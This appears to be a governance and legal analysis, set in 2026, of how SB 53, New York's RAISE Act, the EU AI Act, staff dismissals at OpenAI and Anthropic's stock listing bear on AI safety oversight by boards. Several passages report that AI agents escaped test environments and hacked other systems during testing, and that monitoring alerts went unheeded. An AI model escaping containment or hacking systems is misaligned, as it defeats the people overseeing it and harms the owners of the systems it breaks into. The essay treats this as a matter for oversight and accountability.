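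The channel is a weak warning system, partly because quarterly reports are slow. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert only weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so a report at the end of the next quarter would have come too late. The channel also depends on employees recognizing a problem and reporting it. The staff who received that alert saw no danger and let the test continue, so they had nothing to report. Directors would need a separate rule for urgent alerts, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

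### How a voluntary sentence becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance in a framework and to follow that framework. Suppose such a company puts the White House accord into practice by writing, "An independent committee of our board will receive the external auditor's report before we release a frontier model." If this sentence appears only in a press release, the company can ignore it without breaching its duty to follow the framework. Once the company copies the sentence into the framework, ignoring it would breach that duty.

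Managers then release a model on a Friday and send the committee the auditor's report the following Tuesday. The company has failed to comply with its own framework, so the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If it also announces that the committee had the report before the release, it has probably made a misleading statement, which is a separate violation. A safety employee who knows the dates can report both violations, and the directors must receive that report within the quarter. They would have a warning of unlawful conduct, which Delaware courts take more seriously than a warning of ordinary business risk.

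California made the company liable for breaking the rule about the committee, although the state neither wrote the rule nor required the company to adopt it. The accord's planned industry standards could gain legal force in a similar way, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices." If the six signatories agree on a standard for auditors, each will have to address it in a document that the attorney general can enforce.

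The exact wording then matters a great deal, as it did for OpenAI in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

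The dispute led to no known penalty. A court would have had to decide what OpenAI's wording meant before deciding whether the company had violated it, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ended the dispute by explaining what it had intended, but now the attorney general can ask a judge whether that explanation fits the text.

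### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so New York cannot yet enforce it.

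The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Signatories also commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing these risks, for example to a board committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

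Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. California's maximum may cost such a company less than delaying a model by a day, but the European maximum is large enough to affect its decision about when to release one.

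The Commission may soon use its powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority, The Next Web reported. OpenAI could make a serious case for the exemption, since its breach mainly involved a research model it did not intend to release. SB 53 has much smaller penalties, but it expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

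Congress could override the state laws. Duball reported on September 30, 2026, that earlier attempts had not stopped states from legislating, that Congress was at an impasse over AI, and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The signatories of the Joint Commitment accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its terms into law. A federal law that did this and also overrode the state laws could make the duty to hire an auditor binding but remove California's penalty for breaking a framework.

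### Does the law reward vaguer promises?

If the attorney general can enforce every clear sentence in a framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to replace "will" with "may" and remove any numerical commitment it might not meet. The company in the earlier example could have written that its board committee "will be kept informed as appropriate." Its managers could then have sent the auditor's report whenever they chose without any obvious breach.

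Most developers' existing frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's wording, "may be updated if deemed necessary." They acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but they think this exposure is part of what makes a framework useful for accountability.

Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling's team assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could loosen the other policy, as it did two months later, without risking a penalty for breaking its framework.

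But SB 53 did not create the vague wording. The frameworks that Stelling's team scored low were written before the law took effect, and xAI had removed its thresholds the month before Newsom signed it. Even without a legal duty, companies had reasons to avoid precise promises, including wanting to keep up with competitors. A better test will be to score later frameworks on the same criteria and see whether the language becomes weaker.

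The law also limits how far a company can weaken its commitments. A framework has to cover every topic on the state's list, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company publishes one that does not comply. A company that replaces "before release" with "as appropriate" has to publish the change and justify it, which gives directors and journalists something specific to ask about. The ban on misleading statements applies even if the framework is vague, because an executive can still make a specific claim elsewhere, such as saying in an interview that the board reviews every audit before release.

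The objection is therefore right about individual sentences, especially those that go beyond what the law requires. A company that volunteers an exact rule about board review takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Lawmakers could remove much of that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to specify who approves a release, what evidence that person must see and when the board receives it. The EU's code partly does this by specifying what a framework must contain. Until US law does the same, directors can ask management to put these details in the framework, and should ask for written reasons if management prefers "may" to "will."

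## Staff accusations and Anthropic's stock market listing, autumn 2026

Directors who doubt an executive's account of safety can ask the employees who do the safety work. In autumn 2026, several safety employees at Anthropic and OpenAI made their concerns public. Two resigned with warnings, and three others wrote to OpenAI's safety committee after the company fired them. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public, which gave outside investors a financial reason to check what its executives say and a right to sue over some false statements.

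### Two resignations and an earlier warning

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving the company. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported his concern that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

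Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That doesn't answer Coxon, because a company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still take part in a dangerous race. Anthropic also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM said sets out when to slow development. But since February, the policy had committed Anthropic to delays only under two conditions that depend on competitors.

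Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agreed with Coxon. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports his view that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. He considered today's models low risk but worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves. Anthropic's directors could therefore have learned of these doubts by asking him, even if nobody had resigned.

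David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned about a month after Coxon and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," an approach he thought no longer worked for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of care than its statement.

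Coxon mainly made a forecast, which directors can weigh using largely public evidence. Robinson's complaint is more useful to them because his job let him compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. A director could ask him which launches were rushed and which checks suffered. Neither man is known to have accused an executive of misleading the board, so a Delaware judge would probably not treat either resignation alone as a red flag. Still, a member of the safety committee could easily interview every departing safety researcher without managers present.

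Twenty House Democrats described a more specific warning in an October 29 letter to Sam Altman. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The lawmakers relied on a *New York Times* report, so their account is secondhand. If it is accurate, the employees had identified the weakness behind the breach while OpenAI still had time to fix it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the directors.

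Directors also need to know how widely employees share a concern. Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports that some experts were convinced people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause training new models. A director who talks to one worried researcher could mistake a minority view for the general one. But the worry was not confined to a few people, as 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for a slower pace of development.

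The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable defense of moving risk specialists into the teams that build the models, since a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. But directors may no longer have one team to question about all of a model's risks, and the specialists now report to managers who want to finish the model.

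### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A week later the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter and their posts on X give these accounts of the dismissals:

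| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the breach | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests, and talks with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
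| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

The researchers believe these reasons were pretexts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In their letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.

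According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that the three researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR supported the researchers' recommendations and included the assurance, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

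OpenAI did not disclose which rules the three researchers had broken or how, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The most specific allegation, in the House Democrats' letter, is that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was working at the time at Redwood Research, which had examined the breach with METR. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

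Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct. Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email to send his memo to OpenAI's directors in 2023. Still, the employees who turned on the feature destroyed the record that could best have cleared them. If OpenAI required employees to keep their work messages, they also broke that rule, whatever the messages contained.

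Both sides' accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI usually ignored, and the company might have enforced it because their work had become inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues wrote that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time." If so, OpenAI would have a harder time calling its policies clear, but the researchers would also be more likely to have misjudged what those policies allowed.

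### How someone could settle the dispute

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. She says she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes, and again asked the IT department to remove her access. Email logs and her requests to the department would show whether each step happened.

To assess the cases of Korbak and Balesni, an investigator would need the policies in force when they spoke to outsiders, and whatever messages METR, Greenblatt and OpenAI still have. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in others, and when and why it began investigating the three. It would support the company's case if the investigation began with evidence of a leak, and the researchers' case if it began soon after an argument over safety.

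OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish this evidence, such as employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but those reasons do not explain why it would withhold the details from the researchers themselves. Korbak said nobody had put anything in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns.

A court could compel both sides to produce records. California's whistleblower law for AI developers would help the researchers most if they had warned managers or the authorities about a serious danger, because it does not expressly protect conversations with outside research groups. If the researchers proved that a protected warning had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The House Democrats asked many of the right questions and wanted answers by November 13,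 but their letter does not compel a reply.

The SSC could act faster than a court. It could hire a lawyer who reports only to the committee, give the researchers the specific allegations and publish a finding on each one. OpenAI published no such findings after its 2024 review of Altman's firing. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would be the natural supervisor. Paul Christiano might have to step aside, because METR began as part of a research center he founded.

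No public account describes a director taking part in the decision to dismiss the three. Korbak said the news came from OpenAI's head of safety. But the letter describes two possible connections between directors and the dispute. The researchers wrote that Balesni had discussed his monitoring work with board members, whom they did not name. If so, those directors know firsthand whether he had permission for at least some of what he did. The letter also mentions a rumor that the researchers had shared a board-level memo, an accusation they say OpenAI never put to them.

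The SSC had its own reason to ask about the dismissals, because it was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face breach. Managers had removed two people who investigated the breach, including METR's main technical contact. The managers may have had sufficient cause, but a committee that depends on such people for information should hear the evidence for dismissing them before they leave. There is no public sign that the SSC did.

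### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It published its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on November 19. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest initial public offering ever. The amount raised was only about 5% of the valuation.

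Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The prospectus describes who holds each class and what rights it carries.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
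| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so issuing more stock does not dilute their control. Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the other six founders. Public investors can vote on three of the directors, but the founders can decide those elections by themselves.

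The founders' votes do not count in choosing the Trust's four directors. If those four voted to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board but could not remove the four or reinstate him. This answers part of the old criticism that the Trust might be powerless. The directors would still need enough staff to stay, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

Anthropic also disclosed that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. A chair usually has a large influence over what directors discuss. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder has most of the votes. It therefore needs an independent audit committee but not the majority of independent directors that Nasdaq normally requires. The Trust's appointees could still provide that independence.

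Stokel-Walker found that changing this structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. This is partly because Delaware law requires directors to propose a change to the corporate charter before stockholders can vote on it. The Trust's appointees have a majority of the board, and the founders have a majority of the general vote. Neither group can ordinarily change the charter alone, and public stockholders cannot change it without both.

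No known document gives Anthropic's board a general right to decide whether to release a dangerous model, and the company's safety policy leaves most of these decisions to management. The board could give itself that right by passing a resolution, and the Trust's four directors would have enough votes to pass it.

### What investors can sue over

A stock market listing can make a company liable for damages over some false statements about safety. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defense if the statement was false.

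Directors can also be liable, but they have a defense if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This standard is stricter than Delaware's rule on good-faith reliance. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court held that an outside director had not investigated reasonably when he relied on the officers' assurances that all was well, even though he had joined the board only about a month before the offering. An Anthropic director who approved a factual claim about safety tests because the chief executive had vouched for it could lose the defense for the same reason.

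Investors who sue over statements made after the listing mainly use Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. They must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their losses. Promises about the future are especially hard to challenge if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

Companies sued by investors often argue that general ethical statements are too vague for any investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, promoted the company's code of conduct, then resigned in 2010 over breaches of it. The company's share price fell and investors sued. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for the company, reasoning that a code of conduct expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that every executive will follow it.

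*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) extended the point to statements about legal compliance. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules on government health plans. Regulators then found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new customers in some of those plans. The federal appeals court in New York held that Cigna's statements were too generic to mislead a reasonable investor.

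Specific claims about safety are riskier. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published favorable accident rates before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Investors alleged that the rates were false, and in 2012 a federal judge let their case go ahead. The case later settled for $265 million.

By these standards, Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is probably too general to support a suit. A claim that it had tested a particular model for biological risks before release would be specific enough, because a judge could compare it with dated records. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. If a company wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate but left out strong objections from its own reviewers, investors could argue that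 the omission was misleading.

These laws protect investors from false information, not the public from a dangerous model. A company that candidly warns that its product might cause a catastrophe is harder to sue, and Anthropic has warned about such risks for years. Anthropic's current stockholders would also bear part of any damages.

Stockholders can also sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. The investors suing now need only $2 million of stock between them, whereas the 2% threshold would have required $30 billion at the listing valuation. Winning would be much harder, because Delaware protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. Often the best way to challenge a decision would be to show that the directors were not informed,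 for example because they had approved a release without seeing the test results.

### A statement on the eve of the listing

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the signers "a rare coalition." More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

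The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI progress. This range makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's view, but it also means the signatures don't support any particular remedy. Some signers have ties to a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it.

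The first accusation is well supported, since Anthropic has openly both warned about the technology and kept developing it. The word "quietly" is less fair. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, but Anthropic published that revision and explained its reasons at length. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic kept using its safety policy to reassure people after removing most of the promise to pause.

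After the listing, Amodei gave Anthropic's broader answer to such criticism. He argued that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, The New Voice of Ukraine reported. He also promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, and said the company would not speed up the training and release of models until it had enough confidence that they were safe and under human control. Like the old assurance about the frontier, this last commitment does not define its important terms. Directors could ask him how much confidence is enough, what evidence would provide it and who decides. They could then put the answers in the company's safety framework, where California's attorney general could enforce them.

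The statement may also make some investor suits harder to win, because Anthropic could argue that buyers already knew of its critics' objections to its safety claims. That defense would not cover a fact the company had concealed, such as a failed test, because the signers did not know about it either.

### Whether public stockholders make safety promises stronger

Public stockholders could make it harder for Anthropic to break a specific promise unnoticed. The company now has to publish audited accounts and regular reports, and investors who bet against the stock can profit by finding false statements in them. Before the listing, someone like Gwern or Dustin Moskovitz could complain that Amodei had misled him but had no obvious way to recover anything. Now many more people may have a claim if an executive makes a false factual statement to the market.

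Some stockholders may also care about more than Anthropic's profits. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics who signed the November statement, and the economist Luigi Zingales have argued that companies should serve their stockholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, not only their shares' value. A pension fund that owns stock in thousands of companies has a financial reason to look beyond Anthropic's profits, because an AI disaster could damage all of those companies. But the founders' 50.1% prevents such investors from forcing a change by vote.

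The same voting structure protects the founders from stockholders who want faster releases. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that it was partly meant to shield them from outside pressure. Whether that helps safety depends on the founders, because investors cannot outvote them whether they want to delay a model or release it.

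Investors can still exert pressure by selling. At the listing valuation, a delay that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost stockholders $15 billion. Those stockholders include employees, among them the researchers whose frank advice about danger directors need. A lower price would also make it more expensive to raise money for computing power and to attract staff with stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock because the company must balance their interests against its mission. The size of the offering suggests that few investors were put off, perhaps because they did not expect the mission to cost them much.

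Anthropic's legal form also requires its directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests in every decision, including whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI, by contrast, promised two attorneys general that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. An Anthropic stockholder with $2 million of shares could sue the board for giving safety either too little weight or too much.

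On balance, the listing is likely to make Anthropic's factual statements about safety more reliable, but it also adds pressure to avoid costly promises. Its lawyers now have a reason to prefer vague commitments, which investors can rarely sue over, and its executives have a share price to protect every day. The Trust's four directors are in the best position to resist both pressures, because they do not need public shareholders' votes to keep their seats and can require exact commitments and the evidence behind them.
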